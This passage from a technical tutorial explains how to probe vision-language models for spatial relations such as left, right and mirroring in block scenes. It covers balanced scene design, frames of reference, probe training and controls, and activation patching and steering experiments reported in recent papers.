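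The third design gives the model one picture and describes the operation in words. It is the only one of the three that tests whether the model can work out the result, because no picture shows it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked models what text would look like if the image were rotated 180 degrees. Even models that read the rotated text well when they saw it got almost none right when they had to predict it from the original.

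With a described operation, the words can give the answer away, so the scenes need to be balanced against the verbs. The three blocks from the earlier example can do this. A stays at (0, 0), B always starts at (2, 0), and C starts either behind A or in front of it:

| C before | Operation | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | mirror in the line *x* = 0 | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | half-turn about A | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
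| (0, −1) | mirror in the line *x* = 0 | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | half-turn about A | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the question is whether C ends up behind A or in front of it, the starting picture alone predicts the answer only half of the time, and so does the verb alone, so the model has to combine them. Asking about B would be pointless, because B always ends up on the left.

The same four cases also work as before-and-after pairs for a probe that has to name the operation. Each starting picture occurs with both operations, and so does each final picture, so neither picture is enough alone. But the probe could still succeed by checking whether C moves, since C moves only in the half-turns. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) uses a task that suggests a fix. The task is to decide whether two objects are the same or mirror images, and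 the instructions state that the mirror images may also be rotated. With blocks, a researcher can turn every mirrored layout by a random angle about A, and use random angles for the twists too. A mirrored layout turned about A is still a mirror image of the original, in a tilted line through A. B and C then usually move in both classes, and the classes differ in handedness.

For described operations, *SpatialProbe* adds a control that keeps the picture and the question but applies the operation to an object the question isn't about, so the correct answer stays the same. If the probe's prediction changes anyway, the probe is responding to the wording.

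### Whose left, and which axis

A label such as "left of" is ambiguous until the researcher chooses a frame of reference, the viewpoint that defines directions. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) distinguishes a relative frame, based on the observer, from an intrinsic frame, based on the reference object. A cow has a front, so "to the right of the cow" can mean the cow's right or the observer's. A pen has no front, so only the observer's right applies. The same is true of plain blocks, but a logo on one side could make that side look like a front.

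Language models differ in how they resolve the ambiguity. When a text didn't specify the frame for objects like the cow and the question asked for the camera's view, Qwen2-72B assumed the observer's frame in 96.6% of cases and Llama3-70B in 48.1%. Chen, Wei and Liao (2026) report in *AlloEgo-VLM* that vision-language models are also inconsistent when the frame isn't stated. A probe whose labels assume one frame would therefore look inaccurate on a model that uses the other.

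The simplest remedy is to state the viewpoint in the question, as *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does with "From the camera's viewpoint". Even then, the meaning of "in front of" depends on the language. In English, the block in front of another is the one nearer to the viewer, while in Hausa it is the one further away. Tamil uses front and behind as English does but swaps left and right.

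Directions also lack sharp boundaries. Lee and colleagues accept a direction anywhere within 90 degrees either side of its centre, so a block to the front left counts as both "in front" and "left". A four-way probe needs one label per picture, so diagonal cases must be excluded. Dan treats "between" similarly, counting a statement as true if the objects are within 10 degrees of a straight line and false if they are more than 30 degrees off, and discarding cases that fall from 10 to 30 degrees.

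The verbs "twist" and "mirror" need a frame of reference too. A twist needs a direction of view, since clockwise from above is anticlockwise from below, and a mirroring needs a named line or plane. Bisk and colleagues treat a block's heading as its rotation about the Y-axis, so Y points upwards in their simulator. The crowdworker who wrote that McDonald's "mirrors Twitter across the Y-axis" evidently meant a line running up the screen. In three dimensions, a literal reflection across a vertical axis is a half-turn about that axis, which is a twist.

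### Balancing and splitting the scenes

Placing blocks at random does not balance the labels. If blocks A and B land independently and uniformly across the width of a table, a probe given only A's position can reach 75% accuracy by predicting "A is left of B" when A is in the left half and "A is right of B" otherwise.

Filling a grid systematically doesn't solve this either. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, put two shapes in every combination of cells on a 9 × 9 grid, 6,480 scenes in all. This is a good way to test whether a model's accuracy depends on where the objects are, and in *CIVET* it did. But when the shapes are in different columns, you can predict left or right correctly 78% of the time from the column of one shape alone.

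On a table with edges, left and right can't be perfectly balanced for every position of both blocks, because a block at the far left can't be to the right of anything. If the probe reads the tokens of block A, the researcher can keep A away from the edges and put B on its left and right equally often for each position of A. B's position will still partly predict the relation, so the researcher should report the accuracy achievable from B's position alone next to the probe's accuracy.

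The same approach works for other visual cues. For each relation, Dan names a cue that could stand in for it, such as an object's height in pixels for "taller", and generates scenes until four groups are equally large: true statements where the cue gives the right answer, true statements where it gives the wrong one, and the same two groups for false statements. Answering from the cue alone then scores exactly 50%. Half of the statements are negated and each template has three paraphrases, so that the wording doesn't predict the answer. Rizzoli and colleagues also shuffle the answer options so that every order is equally common.

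Their results suggest checking first that the model can identify the block colours. LLaVA-NeXT 13B scored only 2 out of 100 at identifying cyan, while Qwen2-VL 7B scored at least 97 on all six colours. LLaVA-NeXT could therefore fail a spatial question about a cyan block because it can't identify the colour.

Once the scenes are balanced, the researcher has to split them into training and test sets. A layout, its mirror image and all its turned versions belong in the same set, as do the four versions of each matched scene that Ma and colleagues rendered. The test set should also contain new blocks. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) separate three levels of difficulty: a single object in a new place, a familiar pair in a new layout, and a pair of objects that never appeared in any training pair. Training on more kinds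 of objects improved performance at all three levels, while more layouts made little difference. They trained small models from scratch on pictures ten pixels long, so it is only a guess that a probe would also gain more from extra logos than from extra layouts.

### Labels from the verb and labels from the geometry

In a dataset of human instructions, each step can have a verb label, which records whether the writer used "mirror", and a geometric label, which records whether the blocks ended up in mirrored positions. In the McDonald's example from the 2018 corpus, the verb label is "yes" for one of the nine instructions, while the geometric label has the same value for all nine. It makes sense to store both, because a probe for the verb label tests whether the model encodes the word, and a probe for the geometric label tests whether it encodes the arrangement.

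The geometric label needs a line fixed in advance. Any two positions are mirror images across the line midway between them, so without a fixed line every placement would count as a mirroring. The line could be the middle of the existing structure or a strip painted on the table. The label also needs a tolerance. For example, a placement could count as mirrored if it is within a tenth of a block length of the calculated position, and as not mirrored if it is more than half a block length away. Placements in between would be left out.

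The most informative scenes are those where the instruction's wording and the block placement give different labels. In some, the blocks are symmetric but the instruction says "put to the right of", and in others the instruction says "mirror" but the placement is far from symmetric. If the two labels always agree in the training set, nobody can tell which one the probe has learned.

Researchers can also use the verb label to quickly check the scenes, since the verb can't affect image tokens that come before the instruction. If a probe on those tokens still predicts the verb on new scenes better than chance, the "mirror" scenes look different from the others, and the researchers need to rebalance them before testing anything else.

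## Choosing where to read, and training and checking the probe

After balancing the scenes and labels, a researcher chooses which of the model's activations to give the probe. This choice affects what the probe's score means, because an activation can contain only the information that has reached its token and layer.

### Four places to read

*SpatialProbe* compared four places to read from in 18 open models, using questions about rendered tabletop scenes. The table shows the average accuracy of its linear probes, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. "Fit" is the question of whether two shapes built from cubes fit together as they stand.

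| Where the probe reads | What can have reached it | Position | Orientation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output, after the projector | The picture | 87.7 | 48.6 | 19.4 |
| The object's image tokens | The picture and any text before it | 93.9 | 58.1 | 19.6 |
| The object's name token | The picture and the question up to the name | 86.1 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
| The answer token | The picture and the whole question | 84.5 | 54.0 | 4.3 |

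The encoder output is what the language model receives from the picture, before any text can influence it. It can't contain a comparison of two pictures, because the encoder processes each one separately. In *SpatialProbe*, a probe on the encoder output for pictures from before and after a movement predicted how far the object had moved no better than a probe with only one of the pictures. A probe on the object's image tokens inside the language model beat the one-picture probe by 26.6 percentage points.

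A researcher who reads a block's image tokens has already located the block, so a good score doesn't show that the model could find it by name. *SpatialProbe* also gave its relation probes the difference between two objects' activations. For the opening example, the probe's score would be

score = **w**·(**h**_UPS − **h**_Nvidia) + *b*

If each activation linearly encodes its own block's horizontal position, this subtraction is enough to distinguish left from right, even if the model has never compared the blocks. A high score therefore shows that the model encodes both positions. To test whether it also encodes the relation, the researcher can read the UPS tokens alone, in scenes where the position of UPS doesn't predict the answer.

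A name token can show whether the model has connected information from the picture with the block's name. But in "mirror Nvidia with UPS", the Nvidia token comes before "UPS", so it can't reflect which block the instruction names second. The UPS token comes after the verb and the other name, so it is a better place to look for the result of the operation.

The answer token can draw on everything before it, but it may mainly encode the letter of the chosen option, as in Zou and Marttinen's experiment. Researchers should therefore vary which letter goes with which relation. A probe can also score well at this token by picking up an answer that the model would give without the picture, which a blank-image test can reveal.

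Reading only the answer token can also hide where information was lost. In *SpatialProbe*, the probes found a little information about fit near the picture and almost none from the name token onwards. Reading only the answer token would have suggested that the models never had this information.

### What averaging can destroy

A block usually covers several image tokens, which the researcher has to combine. *SpatialProbe* averages them, giving more weight to tokens that the object covers more fully. Averaging over the whole picture is riskier because a block that covers ten of 576 image tokens contributes less than 2% of the average.

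Averaging can also remove the link between a block and its position. Suppose that the activation for each block were simply the sum of a vector for its logo (**n** for Nvidia, **u** for UPS) and a vector for its side of the table (**l** or **r**). With Nvidia on the left and UPS on the right, the average over the two blocks would be

½(**n** + **l** + **u** + **r**)

Swapping the blocks gives ½(**n** + **r** + **u** + **l**), which is the same vector. No probe trained on this vector could tell the two scenes apart, although the separate activations contain the information needed. Real activations aren't exact sums, so some of that information may survive.

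Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about directions in photographs, where guessing scores 50%. At the answer token, their probes scored 84.9% for left and right, 94.1% for above and below, and 77.2% for front and back. On averaged image tokens, the scores were only 59 to 67%. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model works out the direction at the text tokens instead of taking it directly from the image tokens. But low scores on averaged tokens can't establish this, because the individual tokens may still encode position. *SpatialProbe* tested 18 models, including this one, and found position easy to decode from the tokens of individual objects.

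### Extracting the activations

Researchers can record activations with a few lines of their own code or with a toolkit such as VLM-Lens, by Sheta and colleagues. The user writes a configuration file that names the model, the folder of pictures, the prompt and the layers. The toolkit attaches a function called a "hook" to each of these layers, which copies the layer's output while the model runs. It saves the copies in a database with the picture's path, the prompt and the label. The 2025 list of supported models includes Qwen2-VL but not Qwen3-VL, which users may have to add themselves.

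Sheta and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on CLEVR, a public set of rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. They averaged over all input tokens and trained a small nonlinear network to predict answers about properties such as colour, material and shape. Probes on a Qwen model and on MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many of these properties, while probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B were only slightly better than probes with shuffled labels. Sheta and colleagues interpret this as weaker competence in LLaVA, but averaging could also explain it if LLaVA keeps the information in a few tokens. When using the toolkit on block scenes, it is therefore safer to save the tokens separately and decide later which ones to combine.

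### Training the probe

For relations, *SpatialProbe* uses logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The probe converts its scores for the relations into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Training then minimises

loss = −(average of log *p*) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct relation. The larger λ is, the smaller the weights have to be, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns in the training scenes.

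Researchers choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the training scenes into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each fold has been the test fold once. They then pick the λ with the best average accuracy. *SpatialProbe* groups the folds by object, so that each probe is tested on objects it was not trained on. If scenes have two blocks and are grouped by only one block's logo, the other logo could still appear in several folds. One solution is to divide 20 logos into five groups of four and build each scene from logos in only one group.

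The layer must also be chosen using data separate from the test data. Suppose a model contains no information about the relation, and a researcher tests a probe at each of its 32 layers on the same 400 scenes. The average score would be 25%, but if the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would typically score between 29% and 30%. Reporting only that score would make random variation look like evidence that the model represents the relation. *SpatialProbe* compares 12 evenly spaced layers by cross-validation on its training questions, retrains the probe at the best one and only then uses the test questions. It chooses the layers for some of its interventions separately, because the layer where the relation is easiest to read may not be the one where a change most affects the answer.

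For angles, the researcher trains two penalised linear regressions, one for the sine of the heading and one for the cosine, and combines their predictions *ŝ* and *ĉ*:

predicted heading = atan2(*ŝ*, *ĉ*)

When the activations contain no information about the heading and the headings are evenly spread, both regressions predict values near zero. The formula then returns an arbitrary angle, so it helps to record √(*ŝ*² + *ĉ*²) as well. A confident prediction would give a value close to 1.

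An average error in degrees needs a baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the target values ten times, averaged the resulting errors and calculated

error reduction = 1 − (probe error ÷ control error)

For blocks with a visible logo and evenly spread headings, random guesses are off by 90° on average, so a probe with an error of 18° has an error reduction of 0.8. For plain cubes, whose headings repeat every 90°, random guesses are off by 22.5° on average, so the same 18° error is an error reduction of 0.2.

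An average error can also hide large differences between headings, so it makes sense to report the error separately for each range of headings. *SpatialProbe* trained its probes on classes of directions. In its models, the activations for objects facing towards and away from the camera were 11 to 21 standard deviations apart, while those for objects facing left and right were only 1 to 2 standard deviations apart.

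### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. This shows how the probe scores when there is nothing to learn, which isn't always the theoretical chance level. Liao and colleagues' probes scored 55 to 63% with shuffled labels on questions with two possible answers. The highest score was for "above" and "below", where 69% of the questions had the same answer.

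Shuffling removes every connection between scenes and labels, including misleading ones, so it can't reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut such as one block's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the control. Its probes predict whether an activation from a step of a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Because activations from earlier steps succeed more often, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same step, so that a control probe could still benefit from knowing the step. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. With blocks, a researcher can shuffle the relations only among scenes where UPS stands in the same place, to measure how well a probe can do from the position of UPS alone.

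A control task tests whether the probe could succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an older language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

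selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that the representation is organised by part of speech, because the probe did almost as well on random labels. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and left the part-of-speech accuracy almost unchanged.

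For blocks, the equivalent control task assigns a random relation to each pair of logos. This works only if the test scenes contain pairs from the training scenes, because the probe can't memorise labels for pairs it hasn't seen. If the folds are grouped by logo, the probe will score about 25% on the control task whatever its capacity. Grouping already prevents the probe from relying on memorised logos, so a control task is most useful when there are too few logos to hold some out for testing.

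A word-count baseline is a probe that receives only the number of times each word occurs in the question. If it does better than chance, the wording contains information about the answer. The baseline can't detect clues in the picture.

Comparing the probe's score on the trained model with its score on an untrained one, which has the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of the score depends on training. The difference can be small. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), probes for part of speech scored 97.7% on the first layer of a trained network and 96.76% on the first layer of a random one.

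A probe's score on an untrained network depends on which weights the researcher randomises. The untrained network that Hewitt and Liang used still received ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it scored 96.3%, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all the weights of the language model GPT-2, and a linear probe's score fell from 89.56% to 38.84%. In a vision-language model, a researcher can reset only the language model to see what the trained vision encoder contributes, or reset everything to see what the architecture contributes. Resetting everything is especially important for a block's image tokens, because even an untrained model makes position easy to decode if it adds a vector for each patch's place in the picture.

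The last control is a nonlinear probe, which can find information that a weighted sum misses. In *SpatialProbe*, a network with one hidden layer did no better than the linear probe at predicting whether two shapes fit, which makes it less likely that the models encoded this information in a more complicated form. A higher score from the nonlinear probe would be harder to interpret, because the probe might be computing the answer itself. For example, it could work out handedness by multiplying the blocks' coordinates, even if the model encoded only the coordinates.

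### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising. Memorising is part of learning a language, they argue, and random labels for words don't resemble any real linguistic task. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*:

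*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's estimate of *H*(*T* | *R*) is never too low, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer.

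The same argument makes the original question less interesting. Processing can't add information, so a model's activations can't contain more about the blocks than its input does. If the picture shows clearly which block is on the left, and the activations preserve the picture in any form, the information is there, but how easily it can be extracted varies. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction" but don't define it. A linear probe is one rough way to measure it, and interpreting the result still requires controls.

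Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write a probe's loss as

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, so a low loss alone doesn't settle which.

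Zhu and Rudzicz also compare control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which changes the representation instead of the labels. In theory, with perfect randomisation, the errors of the two methods differ only by irrelevant terms. They write that the methods also "highly agree" in practice, but the rank correlations between the methods were only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings, so the case for equivalence rests on the theory.

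Li and colleagues raise the most practical objection, which is that control-task scores depend on the model being probed. These scores are supposed to measure only the probe's ability to memorise, but in the experiments a linear probe scored 48.75% on random word labels with the trained GPT-2 and 35.76% with the reset one. Words were easier to identify in the trained model, which made their labels easier to memorise. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the model represents identity clearly. For a vision-language model, favouring high selectivity would penalise clear representations of the logos, which the model needs for any instruction that names a block.

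Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Spatial relations raise the same difficulty because they belong to a scene, not to a single logo. Assigning random labels to pairs of logos tests for one kind of memorising, and a researcher has to test for other kinds separately.

Checking selectivity can still prevent hasty conclusions about which layer is better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only reflect how easily the probe could identify the words there.

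### An invented example

Suppose a linear probe at the UPS name token predicts whether UPS is to the left of Nvidia, to its right, in front of it or behind it. The test set has 400 independent scenes, 100 for each relation. A probe that guessed at random would score 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400), or 2.2 points, so its score would usually be within about 4 points of 25%.

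The probe scores 80%, which rules out luck. What else the score shows depends on the controls. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Control | Score that supports the 80% | Score that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 26% | 45%: the labels are uneven or the test has an error, so 25% is the wrong baseline |
| Labels shuffled among scenes with UPS in the same place | 30% | 65%: the position of UPS accounts for most of the score |
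| Random relation for each pair of logos | 31% | 77%: the probe can memorise pairs, so it needs a test on new logos |
| Word count of the question | 25% | 70%: the wording gives away most of the answers |
| Untrained model | 33% | 76%: most of the score doesn't depend on training |
| Nonlinear probe | 82% | 97%: the linear probe misses information, or the larger probe works out the relation itself |

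With the scores in the middle column, the researcher could call the relation decodable. A single score from the right-hand column could change that conclusion, even if the others were fine. For example, a good result with shuffled labels can't offset a word-count score of 70%, because the two controls test for different problems.

Small differences in accuracy should be checked scene by scene. Suppose the trained model scores 80% and the untrained one 76%, a lead of 16 scenes out of 400. If the two probes disagree on 40 scenes, and the trained model's probe is right on 28 of them, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If they disagree on 120 scenes and split them 68 to 52, the lead is still 16, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 17% of the time. *SpatialProbe* uses a paired test of this kind for most of its comparisons.

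### A relation word that almost disappears from the average

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, show how much a probe's result can depend on where it reads and on the baseline. Their main model is CLIP, which judges whether a caption matches a picture by comparing the outputs of an image encoder and a text encoder. They probed only the text encoder.

Their dataset, CASP-VL, uses object and relation labels from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs. Most captions consist of five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table". The researchers replaced one relation in each of 1,491 captions, for example "on" with "beneath", and changed a colour in each of another 2,400. They left the images unchanged.

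They trained a linear probe on the original captions and tested it on edited captions from other images. Their measure, EICS, is the share of edited captions for which the probe predicts the new word, minus the chance level. There are 16 relations, so chance is 0.0625 and the highest possible score is about 0.938. The averages over five splits of the data were:

| What the probe receives | Relation | Colour |
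|---|---|---|
| The changed word's own tokens | 0.930 | 0.917 |
| The token that ends the caption | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| The average of all tokens | 0.093 | 0.309 |
| A word count of the caption | 0.372 | 0.332 |

CLIP represents the whole text with the vector at the token that ends the caption. At that token, the probe identified the new relation in only about 13% of cases, compared with 43% for the word count. In one of the splits, it gave the same prediction before and after the edit for 208 of 242 captions. A nonlinear probe raised the score there only from 0.066 to 0.086, so using a linear probe doesn't explain the result.

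Caption length partly explains the low score at the final token. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, that score rose to 0.487, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.702. The choice of labels also matters. Treating near-synonyms such as "under" and "beneath" as one relation raised the score on full captions to 0.227, while the word count reached 0.375.

The word count is a demanding baseline because the label is a word in the caption. With one sentence, the probe only has to find that word, and it gets the maximum score of 0.938. With five sentences, the caption may contain several relation words, and nothing marks which one is the label. This lowers the score of any probe that receives a summary of the full caption, so 0.070 isn't a direct measure of how badly CLIP represents relations. The comparison does show that a linear probe can extract the relation word much more easily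 from a list of words than from CLIP's summary.

The word-count baseline beat the probe on CLIP's final token at identifying the word, but that doesn't show that a list of words represents space better. "Cat on mat" and "mat on cat" have identical word counts, so a word-count probe can't do better than 50% at telling an original caption from one with its objects swapped. The probe on CLIP's final token did slightly better, at 57.4%. Garg and Shani note that part of this weak result may reflect plausibility, since cups are on tables more often than tables are on cups. They also point out that the 0.930 at the word's own tokens shows only that the probe can identify the word there.

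The result is harder to apply to models that generate answers, because their later tokens can use the relation word directly instead of depending on a single summary vector. Garg and Shani also tested one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a plain grey image. The score was 0.115 at the last input token and at least 0.86 at the word's own tokens. The prompt contained only the caption, with no question about the relation, so information about that word was of little use at the last token. Such information is useful for following an instruction to "mirror" one block with another, so a probe for the verb should use prompts in which the answer depends on it.

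## Reading left, right, above and below: where models encode the layout and whether they use it

A probe that passes its controls shows that a relation such as "left of" can be decoded from a model's activations. Intervening on those activations can then show whether the model uses the relation. Several teams have done both for left, right, above and below, but mostly with flat shapes and photographs, so their results can only serve as predictions for block scenes.

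### Two ways to change an activation

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces some activations from one input with those from another. Suppose picture *x* shows the UPS block to the left of Nvidia, picture *x*′ shows it to the right, and the question is the same for both. The researcher runs the model on *x*′ and stores the activations of certain tokens at layer ℓ. During a second run, on *x*, the stored activations take the place of the original ones:

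**h**_ℓ(*x*) ← **h**_ℓ(*x*′)

The remaining layers then run as usual. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the replaced activations contained information that the model uses. If it doesn't, the information may be in other tokens, or earlier layers may already have moved it there.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the size of the effect with

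restoration = (*P*_patched − *P*_x) ÷ (*P*_x′ − *P*_x)

where each *P* is the probability of the answer "right": after the replacement, for *x* alone and for *x*′ alone. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model now answers as it does for *x*′. They include only pairs in which the model answers both pictures correctly, because otherwise there is no correct behaviour to transfer.

Steering adds a chosen vector instead:

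**h** ← **h** + α**v**

For example, **v** could be the average activation for scenes with UPS on the right minus the average for scenes with UPS on the left, and α sets the strength. Adding any large enough vector can change an answer, so the researcher also needs to add random vectors of the same length and compare the effects. Steering tests a single direction, such as one found by a probe, while an interchange transfers everything that differs between two inputs.

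### Order in a row of coloured squares

Cui and colleagues' pictures of three coloured squares in a row or a column are the closest to a flat block scene. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Their main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gets almost all of these right. It turns each picture into 12 × 12 image tokens, and each square covers 2 × 2 of them.

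The first experiment replaced the activation at the answer token with one from a picture with different colours and a question about the opposite direction. At layers 0 to 19, this changed nothing. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the original picture at the position the other question referred to. From layer 23 on, it named the colour from the other picture. The answer token therefore seems to encode a position first ("third in the row") and the colour only in later layers.

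Cui and colleagues' probes predicted a square's place in a row almost perfectly from the image tokens leaving the projector. To find where this position information comes from, the researchers applied the same probes to the background tokens. Most background tokens in the same column as a square received that square's label, so the predictions formed vertical strips. When the squares were arranged in a column instead, the strips were horizontal.

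Part of the strip pattern has a simpler explanation than the background containing information about the squares. The encoder of Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model adds a vector to each patch for its position in the picture, and patches in the same column share part of that vector. A probe on this model found the strips at the start of the encoder, before any patch had received information from another. Qwen2-VL-7B adds no such vector, and the probe's accuracy on it started at chance, with the strips forming over the first five to ten layers. If the squares always appear in the same three columns, a probe that detects only the column will also score perfectly on "first", "second" and "third".

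Cui and colleagues separated place from order with two layouts of three squares. With five places numbered from left to right, the squares are at places 1, 2 and 3 in one layout and at 3, 4 and 5 in the other, so place 3 is last in one and first in the other. A probe that detects only place can be right about at most five of the six squares, or 83.3%. With Gemma, a probe trained on both layouts scored 80.8% at the start of the encoder, which place alone could explain, and 99.3% at layer 10, which requires information about order. But a probe trained on one layout and tested on the other scored at most 10% for Gemma and 60% for Qwen2-VL. The activations therefore contain both place and order, but a probe trained on only one layout relies heavily on place. For block scenes, the training set should include the same arrangement at many places on the table.

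### Swapping squares and swapping strips

The next experiment tested whether the model uses the order. In one example, the first picture shows red, green and blue from left to right, and the second has red and blue exchanged. Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens of the red square in the first picture with those of the red square in the second, and did the same for blue. Each colour keeps its place in the sequence of tokens, but its activations now come from the opposite side of a picture.

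Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. When the researchers swapped the whole strips, the model switched its answer to "blue" for the square to the left of green. This worked at the projector's output and in the language model up to layer 24 of 28. Swapping strips also worked for other shapes and for pictures of real objects, and swapping diagonal strips worked for questions such as "above and to the left of".

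A probe may therefore read a block's position from its own image tokens even if those tokens alone have little influence on the answer. Intervening only on those tokens could then lead to the wrong conclusion that the model doesn't use position. Swapping strips is harder in a crowded block scene, however, because a strip would usually contain parts of other blocks.

Cui and colleagues then removed the information about order from the image tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing would score 33%. Swapping only the squares' tokens at layers 11 to 20 now flipped the answer. The language model had rebuilt the order, presumably from the tokens' positions in its input. Further swaps with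 shifted rows showed that the rebuilt code represents almost only relative order, while the encoder's represents both order and position.

Cui and colleagues describe the language model's contribution as a backup. The experiment shows that the language model can rebuild the order, but provides weaker evidence that it does so when the picture is intact. Salazar and colleagues found that when they blocked the usual route of visual information, models could switch to another route and still answer correctly. They warn that removing something can reveal what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does.

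Two of the five models that Cui and colleagues tested differ from this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the projector's output had no effect, and the swap worked only from layer 1 of the language model. This is probably because the model also feeds features from inside the encoder into the language model's first layers, so replacing only the projector's output leaves much of the original picture in place. In Pixtral-12B, the swap worked only at layers 8 to 17, and less clearly for most columns. Its language model appears to work out the order by itself, and does so poorly, answering only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

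### Strengthening the signal in photographs

Cui and colleagues used steering on photographs, because photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one factor. They added the directions their probes had found to every image token and asked the model, for instance, whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. They counted an item as correct only if the model answered correctly with the options in both orders, so chance accuracy is 25%.

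| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures corrected, best strength for each item | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Same, random directions | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Failures corrected, one strength for all items | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Same, random directions | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy on all items before steering | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on all items after steering at strength 6 | 53.6% | 70.9% |

The figures in the first row are upper bounds, because they count a photograph as a success if any of the strengths worked. With a single strength, the probes' directions still did much better than random ones. But steering can also make right answers wrong, and for Gemma it did this to 18.5% of them, which cancelled nearly all of the gain. There is good evidence that these directions influence both models' answers, but only Qwen2-VL-2B became clearly more accurate overall.

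It is also unclear why the method works. According to the published formula, it adds the same vector to every image token, so the difference between tokens on the left and right doesn't grow. Any improvement must come from the way later layers process the shifted tokens. Directions from a left-right probe corrected 33% of the above-below failures, almost as many as directions from an above-below probe (35%), while random directions corrected 2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that both axes share a code for "first" and "second", but a less specific effect on how the model processes the picture could produce the same result.

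Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, use a rule that does enlarge existing differences:

**h** ← **h** + α((**h** − **μ**)·**v**)**v**

Here **μ** is the average activation and **v** is a vector of length 1 that points from one answer to its opposite, say from "left" to "right". The rule pushes an activation on the "right" side of the average further that way and leaves an activation at the average unchanged. The researcher doesn't have to know the correct answer.

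They applied the rule to attention heads, the components that copy information from some tokens to others. They ranked the heads by patching each one separately between pictures with the two objects swapped. Disabling a few of the highest-ranked heads removed at least 90% of the models' preference for the correct answer: typically 1 of 272 in Gemma 3 4B, 7 of 832 in Ministral 3 3B and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL3.5-4B. When they kept only those heads and disabled the rest, the preference disappeared, and they had to keep at least 71% of all heads to recover half of it. The few heads are therefore necessary, but they don't form a separate mechanism for spatial relations.

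Steering these heads raised average accuracy by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which was already at 96.5%. A standard method that adds a fixed vector to heads chosen with probes had almost no effect. The two methods differ in both the heads they steer and the steering rule, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

### Spatial IDs on the name tokens

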